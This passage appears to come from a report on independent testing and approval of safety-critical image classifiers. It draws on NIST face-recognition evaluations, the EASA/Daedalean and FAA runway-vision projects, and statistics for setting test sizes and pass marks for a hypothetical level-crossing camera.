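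Since July 2026 NIST has offered another arrangement, in which an outside organisation supplies the images. In the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) describes two tracks. Data providers submit a task and a dataset that others cannot access. Model providers submit models for NIST to test on that dataset. A railway could in principle submit crossing pictures and learn how leading models label them without building a test centre. NIST handles both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

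The first three tasks are for vision-language models, which take a picture with some text and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials for each:

- 3,000 for recognising public safety events
- 10,000 for checking pictures of variations in human DNA
- 641 for reading images from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons

NIST scores the quantum task by mean squared error, a measure for numerical answers, so that task is not classification in the strict sense.

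AITE is at an early stage. NIST plans four phases, starting with a "very limited number" of additional tests and models and eventually covering hundreds of tasks. AITE launched with results from one model, and the overview lists only "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025, although the evaluation period was due to begin in August 2026. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST also warns users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, so a good score for recognising public safety events would be weak evidence of how a model would perform at a level crossing.

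Whoever supplies the task also has a say in how to weigh different errors. For public safety events, NIST uses a detection cost function, which in its usual form adds up misses and false alarms after multiplying each by a weight. Suppose the railway did this for the two hypothetical cameras described earlier. On the same 10,000 scenes, camera A missed 50 obstacles and raised no false alarms, while camera B missed 40 and raised 560 false alarms. If a miss counts *c* times as much as a false alarm, the costs are:

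camera A: 50*c*

camera B: 40*c* + 560

Camera B has the lower cost only if *c* is greater than 56. Each developer would know which weight to argue for, so the regulator and the operator should choose the weight before they see any results.

### Who may publish

NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) bars anonymous entry and commits NIST to publishing all results with the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without a record only until NIST receives its software, so it cannot wait for its score and then withdraw unrecorded. In return, NIST protects the software as proprietary, uses it only for the agreed test and does not share it without written permission.

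*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The rate of false positives, in which the software mistakes two people for one, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photos, it was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. It was also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. The rate of false negatives, in which the software fails to match two photos of the same person, usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

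Some algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. According to NIST, Patrick Grother thought more diverse training data might reduce the differences, but he stressed that the study had not examined causes.

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. For one table in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST adjusts each algorithm so that, overall, it mistakes 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people for the same person. If one of two equal-sized groups had ten times the error rate of the other, their rates would be about 5.5 and 0.5 in 100,000. NIST therefore also publishes the best and worst rates among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex. For the crossing camera, the partners should likewise agree to publish separate miss rates for children, wheelchair users and people lying on the ground.

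It is hard to tell how much publication has improved the software. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported in 2022 that the demographic differences had shrunk, but that it was difficult to measure by how much. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from 2026, concludes that great gains in accuracy have not eliminated these differences. Developers may have improved their algorithms because of the published tables, or because training methods got better anyway. Buyers can at least now see which algorithms have the smallest differences.

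The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of NIST, has almost the opposite policy on publication. It makes agreements with companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose AI models. In slides from March, NIST (2026) says these agreements provide access to models before and after release, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers can try to get around a model's safeguards. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI later agreed to tests before release.

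CAISI's agreements target national-security risks, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. CAISI does not use the agreements to measure how often a model mislabels images, so a railway could not rely on a good result from CAISI's tests when choosing a crossing camera.

Secrecy is easier to justify for such risks, because a published method of misuse could do damage before the developer fixes the model. But it leaves outsiders unable to judge the tests. Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear what standards CAISI would use. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, wrote that the centre would need to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". NIST's press release about the agreements is no longer on its website.

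NIST has a looser rule for a research programme on contactless fingerprint scanners. Its template agreement lets a company that supplies a scanner request the images and measurements from it and distribute them with a disclaimer. This suits research, but a company with two good results and one bad one might distribute only the good ones.

The crossing project could publish its methods and error rates and hold back only the details of successful attacks until the developer has fixed the weakness or an agreed date has passed. Without that date, a developer that was slow to fix the weakness could keep the details secret for years.

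### Who pays, and what follows a bad result

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes the institute's evaluations as "independent, free, open, and public". Free entry helps small firms and keeps the laboratory financially independent of developers. But the laboratory's public budget and computers limit how much it can test. NIST limits how often developers can submit software partly to save computing resources, and its face and iris tests stopped for just over a month in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*.

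Fees let a laboratory grow with demand, but they can also slow it down. At the Air Force workshop, Marshall Kendrick, who works on testing command systems, said that a test unit that depends on fees struggles with new problems because it needs a contract before it can hire people or build anything. For the crossing camera, the developer could pay a fixed fee whatever the outcome, and the regulator could choose the laboratory, so that the laboratory would have less reason to worry about losing a customer.

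A bad result in NIST's face tests has no direct legal effect. NIST publishes it, and the developer can submit a new version four months later. If the software crashes, NIST sends the developer whatever diagnostic information it has and asks for a corrected version. The stated aim of CAISI's agreements is "voluntary product improvements". These arrangements are reasonable for research and comparison, but an approval test needs firmer rules.

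The first rule should limit the number of attempts or account for how many were made. Suppose an inadequate classifier has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer may try three times, each time with new pictures, the classifier has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, chance of passing at least once. The regulator should therefore see the results of every attempt, including failures.

The partners should also agree that confidentiality must not delay warnings to other operators of the same version. Individual testers need protection too. NIST's face recognition agreement, for example, explicitly preserves whistleblower rights, including the right to report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

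### How such projects go wrong

Developers who expect to do badly can choose not to take part. If ten crossing cameras had miss rates of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, and only the three best entered, the published average would be 2%, while the average for all ten would be 5.5%. A reader who takes the table for a survey of the market will think the technology is much better than it is.

NIST also lets companies enter prototypes that they don't sell. This is useful for research because it shows what will soon be possible, but a buyer has to check that the version on offer is the one NIST tested.

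A veto over publication can do harm even if the developer never uses it, because testers who need permission may soften their reports. But the developer has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and correcting mistakes, so it could get 30 days to comment on a draft before the laboratory makes the final decision on publication.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Delegated certification at Boeing showed the risk of having people check their own employer's work, but public testers may have divided loyalties too. Jacob Martinez, whose Air Force squadron does cyber testing, said that industry pays AI experts more than he can. A tester may therefore hope to work for the developer one day. Close cooperation can also make the regulator reluctant to reject a camera that its staff have spent two years helping to improve. Having different people advise the developer, score the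 test and decide on approval would help, but a small regulator may not have enough specialists.

Using outside data providers creates a further conflict of interest if a company supplies both the images and one of the models, because it has seen images that its rivals are not allowed to see. The simplest rule would be to leave that company's model out of the ranking for that task.

Buyers may also mistake an evaluation for an endorsement. NIST requires developers who use its face recognition results to state that the results are not an endorsement, but their marketing can still give a different impression. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its results reinforced its "leadership in trusted biometrics", and ROC (2025) claimed that its results "demonstrate more than technical superiority".

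An executive of the fingerprint company TECH5 said that buyers of large identification systems use NIST's tests "as a reference", according to Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*. Staff at the US border agency also rely on NIST to evaluate the algorithms they use, FedScoop reported. Both groups are right to prefer a neutral test to sales material, but they risk applying the results to conditions that the test did not cover.

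Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after face recognition software linked him to an assault he had not committed. The police had searched with a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition errors, and it blames both the software and the way people used it. A high score on passport-style portraits would not have justified that search. Grother and colleagues advise owners to measure the accuracy of their own algorithm on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. A railway should likewise test a camera at its own crossings, regardless of how the camera has scored elsewhere.

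### Should developers be free to refuse?

Voluntary schemes have clear advantages. They can start without a new law, include foreign developers, and change their tests as the technology changes. Companies may also offer more than the law could easily demand, as the waived terms of service in CAISI's agreements suggest. Hundreds of developers have voluntarily joined NIST's face recognition tests, which have made public both the strengths and the weaknesses of the software.

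The main objection to a voluntary scheme is that it has the least influence over the developers who most need testing. It also gives developers bargaining power, because they may all refuse to take part if a laboratory insists on publishing everything. The scheme also depends on the politics of the day. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Trump administration dropped earlier AI security reviews as too burdensome, then arranged voluntary tests with developers and began to consider mandatory ones.

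Market competition probably contributed a lot to the success of NIST's face tests. Many developers compete for buyers who read the results tables, so a company that stays out can lose sales. A crossing camera may have only two or three suppliers and one customer, the national railway. Competition alone might not persuade those suppliers to submit to a public test.

A voluntary scheme seems better for research and comparison, where frankness matters more than complete coverage. The case for compulsory testing is much stronger when the results decide approval, because the people on the crossing cannot choose which camera watches them. A railway would not necessarily need a new law to require testing, since it could refuse to buy any camera unless the developer had agreed to an independent test and to publication before seeing the results.

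## From hazard to requirement: the runway-vision projects

Some of the best-documented joint projects on safety-critical cameras come from aviation. Their networks use pictures of a runway to estimate the aircraft's position relative to it, so they output numbers such as a distance and an angle and are not strictly classifiers. A slightly wrong estimate can still be useful, whereas a label is either right or wrong. Ordinary software can also smooth a series of position estimates, and it can draw the detected runway edges on the picture so that a pilot sees whether they fit. This check isn't possible when a crossing classifier overlooks a man, because there is no outline to draw.

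The work around the network carries over much better, because engineers still have to decide which failures are dangerous, state the operating conditions, collect images that match them, and keep the test images from the developer.

### Working back from a collision

Aviation engineers usually start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list a system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong output that nobody noticed. For example, trains wait if the level-crossing camera stops working, but a train may hit a car if the camera wrongly reports "clear" and nobody notices.

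The partners then have to decide how often the dangerous error may happen. Suppose the barriers at a crossing come down 50 times a day, and something is left on the tracks once in every 10,000 closures, or about 1.8 times a year. A classifier that labels 1 in 1,000 blocked scenes "clear" would make that error about once in 550 years at this crossing. Across 136 such crossings, the number with automatic obstacle detection on Britain's main line, it would make the error about once every four years. If the railway will tolerate only one such error in a century across all of them, the classifier may miss at most about 1 in 25,000 blocked scenes, unless a second safeguard catches most of its mistakes.

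The traffic figures are invented, but the calculation turns a concern about collisions into a requirement that a laboratory can test: "With a person or vehicle between the barriers, in daylight and with visibility above 200 metres, the classifier shall output 'clear' in no more than 1 in 25,000 scenes." The requirement specifies the error, the conditions and the limit, and testing a limit that low takes a great many pictures.

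Aviation engineers also grade each failure by its effects. The grade determines an assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developer must design, check and document the function. Level A is for catastrophic failures, which could kill several people or destroy the aircraft, and level D is for minor ones.

The same network can need different levels of assurance in different jobs. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) consider two uses of one runway camera. In the first, a display shows guidance to a pilot, who can also look out of the window. In the second, the guidance goes straight to an autopilot with no human involved. A pilot may notice a wrong angle, but the autopilot will follow it, so full autonomy calls for more evidence.

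A human supervisor does not always lower the level, though. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assigns level A to a hypothetical steering system whether or not a person can override it. The aircraft has already touched down, so the person presumably has little time to react. Before a railway that keeps a signaller as a backup for its camera accepts weaker evidence about the classifier, it should therefore find out whether the signaller would notice a wrong "clear" in time.

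### What EASA and Daedalean agreed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has carried out two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used runway guidance as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera that detects other aircraft. Under such agreements, which EASA calls innovation partnership contracts, the company gets access to the agency's expertise, and the agency learns about a technology before anyone applies to certify it.

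The second project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), states that nothing in it is binding advice and that nobody may take it as a sign that EASA will certify anything. Daedalean alone holds the copyright, although six of the 13 listed authors work for EASA. Anyone who wants to reproduce more than short quotations needs the company's written consent.

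EASA and Daedalean published 104 of the 135 pages of the report on the first project. The public report on the second project did not include an appendix on graphics processors until January 2024, more than two and a half years after the work ended. A company can have good reasons to withhold design details, but outsiders cannot judge how much the missing pages matter.

These projects also differ from the American nuclear agreement that forbids the regulator and the industry's research institute to draw conclusions together. EASA and Daedalean wrote their conclusions jointly, and EASA then used them in its guidance. So Daedalean helped write the method by which EASA may later assess it and its competitors. Daedalean could easily have favoured the kinds of evidence it was good at producing, even without meaning to. But few companies had a working system to learn from in 2019. Cima and colleagues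 also report that the French white paper on machine learning in certified systems came to compatible findings, which is some reassurance that the method does not suit only Daedalean.

### The W-shaped process

The main product of the two contracts is a development method called the W-shaped process. Aviation engineers traditionally draw development as a V. They work down the left side from the requirements for the aircraft to those for each component, then up the right side, testing each component and finally the whole aircraft. The W adds a second dip in the middle for the training data and the trained model. It has nine steps:

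1. **Requirements.** Engineers derive what the network must do from the requirements for the whole system, and check that the result is complete and correct.
2. **Data management.** They define the operating conditions, collect and label pictures, and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Ideally a different team builds the test set from the written requirements. If that team comes back with a different kind of picture, the requirements were ambiguous.
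3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the developer chooses the error measures, the target values and the types of network to try.
4. **Model training.** The developer trains several versions, compares them on the validation set and records each experiment so that others can repeat it.
5. **Learning process verification.** The developer runs the chosen version on the test set and looks for systematic errors and for sensitivity to small changes in the picture.
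6. **Model implementation.** Engineers convert the network for the computer on the aircraft. They may store its parameters with fewer digits or remove some of them.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check that the converted network is still accurate, runs fast enough and works with the software around it.
8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers confirm that nobody used the test pictures for training and that all the data match the requirements.
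9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers test the finished system against the original requirements.

The crossing project could follow this list almost unchanged, because nothing in it depends on the network estimating a position. Setting the error target before training prevents the developer from choosing a figure that the finished network happens to meet. The check after conversion matters because a classifier that did well on the developer's machines may label some pictures differently on a small computer beside the track.

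In practice, developers may also repeat steps. If testing shows that the classifier misses cyclists, the developer will want to add pictures of cyclists and try again. The process allows this, but each reuse of the same test set makes the next score less trustworthy. Following all nine steps also doesn't make a product safe. The process requires an error target but doesn't provide one, so the calculation with trains and obstacles still has to come from elsewhere.

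### Trying the process on a real landing system

From September 2020 to September 2021, the FAA and Daedalean tried the W-shaped process on Daedalean's landing guidance for small aircraft. In the system Balduzzi and colleagues describe, a camera takes six pictures a second. One network finds the runway, and a second extracts six numbers describing the runway's outline from a small crop of the picture. Ordinary software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position, then smooths the results. Four copies of the second network, trained from different random starting points, run side by side. If they disagree strongly, the system treats the estimate as uncertain.

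The stated operating conditions are narrow. The aircraft must be between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles from the runway (about 560 to 3,700 metres), on a glide path of 2.5 to 8 degrees. The sun must be at least 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility must exceed 4 kilometres, and snow must not cover the runway markings. Each limit can become a requirement, and the published sample includes several such requirements, such as identifying runways from 0.3 to 2 nautical miles away.

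The sample also sets limits on the picture itself. Brightness must be between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5. The crossing project would need both kinds of limit, because a railway can plan around "fog" or "after dark", while the equipment can measure brightness in every picture and reject those outside the range. Neither kind is enough alone. For example, a bright, sharp picture may still show a man in grey who is hard to see against a grey road.

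One sample requirement gives the network less than 5 milliseconds to process a picture, but none of the samples sets a maximum error for the position. A tester would therefore have no stated reason to fail the network for being a degree off. A full set of requirements would need an error limit, which would have to come from the hazard assessment.

#### The pictures and what they covered

Daedalean used more than 200,000 labelled real pictures from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus over 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to label a picture, so labelling the real ones took some 1,100 hours. The company set aside validation pictures of increasing difficulty. The easiest came from the same landings as the training pictures, perhaps a fraction of a second earlier or later, so a good score on them means little. Others came from landings that Daedalean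 had left out of the training set, and the hardest came from runways that were absent from it. For the crossing camera, the equivalent would be to leave out whole days at a crossing used in training, and then whole crossings.

Daedalean did not build a test set, because the system was still at the design stage and a suitable one would have taken too much time and money. This is a large gap in a trial of the W-shaped process, which relies on the test set for its unbiased measurement. Balduzzi and colleagues say that their work is not a full certification exercise.

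The number of pictures is also a poor measure of which conditions they cover. Engineers can divide each condition into ranges and count the combinations, or cells, that contain data. Three conditions with ten ranges each give 1,000 cells. If 700 of them held at least one picture, the coverage would be 70%. Some of the 300 empty cells might be combinations that never occur, while others might be real situations that nobody photographed, so someone has to check each one. A cell with one picture also counts as much toward coverage as a cell with 500.

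This method soon needs more data than is available. Six numbers describe an aircraft's position and orientation, and dividing each into ten ranges would give a million cells. The 200,000 pictures could fill at most 20% of these cells, even without dividing them further by weather or runway type. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore need further arguments about how the network behaves in cases that fall between the available pictures. The crossing project would have the same problem with combinations of weather, light, camera angle and kind of obstacle. It could start by filling the cells where an accident is most likely.

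#### The flights in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne made two test flights in Florida in a small Cessna with the camera under its wing. Two FAA staff were invited on board to watch the display and note whether the system found the runway, at what distance, and whether it then lost track of it. Daedalean recorded and analysed the data.

The summary by Balduzzi and colleagues counts 18 approaches but leaves out the final landing of each flight, so there were 20 in all. The appendix also lists 20, although it seems to swap the numbers for the two flights.

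| Flight | Runway | Earlier approaches used for training | Approaches flown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all four, with brief losses on two that included sharp turns |
| 1 | Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Guidance on two and none on the other two |
| 1 | Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | Guidance on a steep approach |
| 2 | Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Guidance on all three despite glare, with a small position error on the first |
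| 2 | Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance on all seven, starting later as the light faded |
| 2 | Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | 1 | No guidance in low light |

AVweb (2022) summed up the flights as a demonstration of "robust performance". The system did give guidance on 17 of the 20 approaches, including five on runways that were missing from its training data. The failures are more useful for writing requirements, because they have such different causes:

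- The brief losses happened because the computer on board could search for the runway only once every 1.4 seconds. This calls for a requirement on the hardware.
- On the two failed approaches at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first. The system recognised that its estimate was very uncertain and gave no guidance. A pilot could simply land without it, but a fully autonomous aircraft would need another source of guidance.
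- The last landing took place in light well below the stated limit, so a lack of guidance was acceptable. But FAA pilots pointed out that they could see the runway in the evening when the system could not. Operating conditions that rely on what a person can see may therefore be too generous for a camera.
- While cruising between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. This is potentially more dangerous than silence, because the output looks valid.

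The position error on the first approach to Vero Beach 12R came from a database, not the network. A single camera cannot tell a narrow runway nearby from a wide one far away, so the system looks up the real width. The stored width was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated distance and height. The estimated distance is proportional to the stored width. If a database gave 31 metres for a runway 32 metres wide, the system would place an aircraft 2 nautical miles away about 115 metres too close to the runway, even with a perfect network. If the crossing camera relied on a stored outline of the track area, knocking the camera sideways would cause a similar error.

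The flights provided little evidence of the system's accuracy. Daedalean compared its position estimates with GPS, which it assumed to be accurate to about 10 metres. On the first approach, the estimates mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. But at the near end of the guidance zone, an error of 10 metres changes the measured angle by almost 0.4 degrees, so GPS was too imprecise there to confirm that the estimates were accurate to 0.3 degrees. Daedalean had also switched off its out-of-distribution detection, which flags pictures unlike those the network was built for, because it was unfinished. An error that happens once in a thousand times could also easily not appear in 20 approaches.

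#### A guarantee about the average

Mathematics can sometimes extend what a limited set of pictures shows. Balduzzi and colleagues give a typical result from statistical learning theory:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the average error on the training pictures, and E_out is the average error over all pictures the operating conditions could produce. The margin ε shrinks as training pictures are added, and δ is the small probability that the training pictures happened to be misleading. Suppose the average error in training is 0.15 degrees, ε is 0.05 degrees and δ is 1%. Then there was at least a 99% chance of collecting training pictures for which the average error on new pictures stays below 0.2 degrees.

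Such a guarantee is valuable, but it covers only the average error. If that average is 0.2 degrees, 1 in 50 pictures could still be wrong by 10 degrees, provided the others were almost exactly right. An aircraft approaching at 68 knots takes 90 seconds to fly from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles, and the camera takes 540 pictures in that time, so about 11 could be badly wrong. The smoothing software would probably remove these errors if they were scattered, but if the sun's glare caused all 11 in a row, the wrong guidance would last almost two seconds.

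Engineers can say much more about how often large errors occur if they know how the errors are distributed. Daedalean's network represents its uncertainty as a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, an average size of 0.2 degrees would mean that only about 1 in 15,000 exceeded 1 degree. Without this assumption, as many as 1 in 5 could. The lower figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption, and the errors most likely to break it are the dangerous ones. If the system mistakes a river for a runway, the error will have little to do with the small inaccuracies to which the curve was fitted.

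The guarantee also holds only if the pictures are independent, but two pictures taken a sixth of a second apart show almost the same scene. If each approach supplied 540 pictures, 200,000 pictures would come from only about 370 approaches. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples, so in the worst case, where all the pictures from one approach share the same error, it would be about 23 times as wide as for 200,000 independent pictures.

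An average is somewhat more informative for a classifier, because it equals the error rate if every wrong label counts as 1 and every right one as 0. But a guarantee that covers all scenes together can still hold when the classifier misses obstacles, just as the hypothetical camera A missed them despite its 99.5% accuracy. The partners would need a separate guarantee for blocked scenes.

### A steering system that exists only on paper

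In July 2026, the FAA published the report by Paul and colleagues at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova. They scored four candidates for their example, giving a lot of weight to whether an AI model already existed and whether the results could be published, and little to the seriousness of a failure. They chose a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. It has cameras on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. The networks estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle at which it is pointing, and a flight computer combines their estimates.

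The model is real but very simple. Other researchers had built it with pictures from a flight simulator, all showing one runway at one airport. They shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels to make the network easier to analyse mathematically. The version in the report was trained on 179,327 pictures from mornings, afternoons, overcast days and nights.

On separate test pictures, its loss (a measure of squared error, so lower is better) was 2.7 for overcast skies, 3.2 for mornings, 3.7 for afternoons and 15.7 for nights. The loss across all 26,396 test pictures is about 6.4, which describes none of the four conditions well. A network trained only on night pictures did even worse at night, with a loss of 21.6. This suggests that a shortage of night pictures is not the only problem, and that the shrunken images may lose important information in the dark.

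It is hard to tell from these figures whether the aircraft would stay on the runway, because the loss combines errors in distance and angle. If it adds the two squared errors in metres and degrees, 15.7 could mean a typical position error of about 4 metres with no angle error, or a typical angle error of about 4 degrees with no position error. Those would be different hazards, so a requirement should set separate limits for each error and each lighting condition.

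#### From failure conditions to requirements

Paul and colleagues trace possible failures through three levels. The aircraft could lose its steering or steer the wrong way if the camera units supply no data or misleading data. Inside a unit, the network may give a wrong answer because a picture is distorted, for example tilted or noisy, or no answer because a filter rejects the picture as too unlike the training data.

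A stricter filter prevents more wrong answers but leaves the aircraft without guidance more often, and after touchdown either can be catastrophic. A rejected picture is less dangerous at the level crossing, because the signals can hold the train. The crossing project could therefore use a much stricter filter, as long as the delays did not lead staff to override the system.

Paul and colleagues then write four requirements. Two specify what the camera unit and its network must compute, but they cover only the angle, not the distance from the centre line, and set no maximum error. Another requires the training data to include all known ordinary variations that can affect the network's output. An inspector could check this only against a list of those variations, and even complete data would not prove that the network had learned to handle them. Paul and colleagues call this requirement notional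 and do not assess its quality.

The remaining requirement deals with wrong answers that the network cannot detect. If all three units disagree for 10 consecutive cycles, the flight computer must announce a failure. This is the most testable of the four requirements, because a tester can feed in three different values and wait for the alarm. It would still need to specify the cycle rate. At six cycles a second the alarm would come in less than two seconds, but at one cycle a second an aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second would travel 300 metres first. In an aircraft without a pilot, the announcement would also have to trigger some action.

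The rule cannot detect a mistake that all three networks share, for example because they were trained on the same pictures. The available training pictures also come only from a simulated camera on the right wing, so the developer would need new pictures for the other two positions. Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple illustration and say that other solutions are possible. For the crossing, a radar might be a better second safeguard than another camera, because it would probably fail in different weather.

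#### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering another way to approve software that existing standards do not fit. The developer would have to argue that a product has three "overarching properties":

- **Intent:** the written requirements correctly and completely describe what the people concerned want. A crossing requirement that covers cars but forgets people lying on the ground would fail here.
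- **Correctness:** the product does what the requirements say under all foreseeable operating conditions. A classifier that meets its error limit by day and misses it at dusk would fail here.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable effect.

Engineers can look through ordinary software for code that no requirement calls for and remove it or show that it is harmless, but nobody can do this with a network's parameters. Paul and colleagues suggest listing every way the network could contribute to a hazard, then covering each with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. Their list includes ordinary wrong answers, even though some mistakes are expected of any network. This is a sensible rule for the crossing too, since a wrong "clear" endangers a passenger even when it falls within the classifier's normal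 error rate.

However, the argument for innocuity depends on the list of failures being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove. Developers must also choose evidence that suits their product for each step of the argument. This makes the method adaptable, but two developers could present evidence of very different quality under the same three headings. The report's open questions include how to put a probability on a network's failures and how to check whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions. A regulator would want answers to both before approving a level A system.

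### What the regulators did with the results

In April 2021, before the second project with Daedalean had ended, EASA opened a consultation on guidance for machine learning that assists people. The draft included Daedalean's runway guidance as an example. Avionics News (2023) reports that EASA issued the guidance in December 2021 and that it requires compliance with the W-shaped process, but "requires" may overstate its legal force. Cima and colleagues describe the draft as a way to anticipate future requirements and as a basis for later formal rules. EASA's 2020 road map likewise put guidelines first and binding rules in a later phase, followed by adaptation towards fully autonomous flight. Developers could therefore use the guidance to prepare an application, but they could not treat it as a settled standard for approval.

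The FAA has been more reserved. It planned to use the Daedalean project to develop its policy on neural networks in small aircraft, but both FAA reports carry a notice that they are not FAA policy. Paul and colleagues propose using their three-property argument only for the network and certifying conventional hardware and software under existing standards where possible. A railway regulator could do the same and keep its established rules for barriers, signals and wiring.

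A shared industry standard has taken longer. In 2019 SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE merged their committees on AI in aviation, and the joint committee grew to more than 500 members. It published a review of the gaps in existing standards in April 2021 and expected to publish a standard for developing and certifying AI products by the end of 2022. The standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, missed that date. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues still warned that existing standards may not be adequate for systems that use AI, and they did not list ED-324/ARP6983 among their references. This suggests that the standard was not yet in general use, though the committee may have published it.

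## Building the test set and establishing an error rate

A requirement such as "no more than 1 wrong 'clear' in 25,000 blocked scenes" is useful only if a laboratory can find out whether a classifier meets it. For the level-crossing camera, the public laboratory could proceed in six steps:

1. Sample scenes from the operating conditions.
2. Have experts who don't work for the developer label each scene separately.
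3. Resolve their disagreements under a written rule.
4. Lock the images away from the developer.
5. Fix the pass mark before anyone runs the classifier.
6. Limit the number of submissions.

### Drawing the scenes

An error rate measured in a test predicts the error rate in use only if the test scenes resemble the scenes in use. MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises evaluators to cover the important characteristics of the targets, the sensor and the surroundings, and to reflect how likely each one is. For the camera, the laboratory could choose crossings, dates and times at random, because staff choosing them would probably visit the nearest crossings in decent weather.

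Picking scenes at random yields plenty of clear ones but hardly any blocked ones. At the assumed rate of 1 obstacle in 10,000 closures, the laboratory would wait about 12 years for 3,000 blocked scenes, even with cameras at all 136 crossings. The laboratory therefore has to stage most of them, using accident and near-miss records to decide who or what should be on the tracks. The measured miss rate applies to real obstacles only to the extent that the staged ones resemble them.

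Staging also changes the mix of conditions, which the laboratory can partly correct. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to re-weight test results by the modelled probability of each class of scene. Suppose the classifier misses 3 of 1,500 blocked scenes by day and 15 of 1,500 by night. The raw miss rate is 0.6%. If 90% of real obstructions happen by day, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.28%. The weights can be wrong, and no weight can make up for a kind of scene that is missing from the test. The laboratory can look for such gaps using the previous section's cells for runway conditions.

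### How many scenes without a miss

Suppose a classifier misses a share *p* of blocked scenes. If the scenes are independent, the chance that it gets all *n* of them right is (1 − p)^n. The laboratory wants this chance to be small for a bad classifier, at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence it requires. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000 blocked scenes with no wrong "clear". For small rates, *n* is close to 3 divided by the miss rate. The limit of 1 in 25,000 therefore needs about 75,000 blocked scenes, and 1 in a billion needs about 3 billion. Clear scenes don't count toward these totals.

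A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 2,000, twice as good as required, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 scenes without a miss. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer, but the laboratory then needs more scenes to keep the same protection against a bad classifier:

| Misses allowed | Blocked scenes needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 |
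|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

In every row, a classifier that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. The developer may be willing to pay for the longer test, because its classifier is less likely to fail that test by bad luck.

The same calculation applies to results already collected. Three misses in 4,000 blocked scenes is an observed rate of 1 in 1,333, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 500.

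The pass mark must also allow for luck. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a sample requirement that the miss rate "in test" be at most 0.1. A laboratory applying this to 100 blocked scenes would accept up to 10 misses, and a classifier with a true miss rate of exactly 10% would have a 58% chance of passing. To keep that chance below 5%, the laboratory could accept no more than 4 misses.

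*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the zero-failure calculation to learned control policies, recommends adding test runs only while certification still looks feasible. Testing in stages this way saves money, but the partners need to plan the stages in advance. Suppose the laboratory tests 2,995 scenes, sees one miss, and only then decides to continue to 4,740 and accept one miss in total. A classifier that misses 1 in 1,000 scenes now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

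### Frames from the same clip

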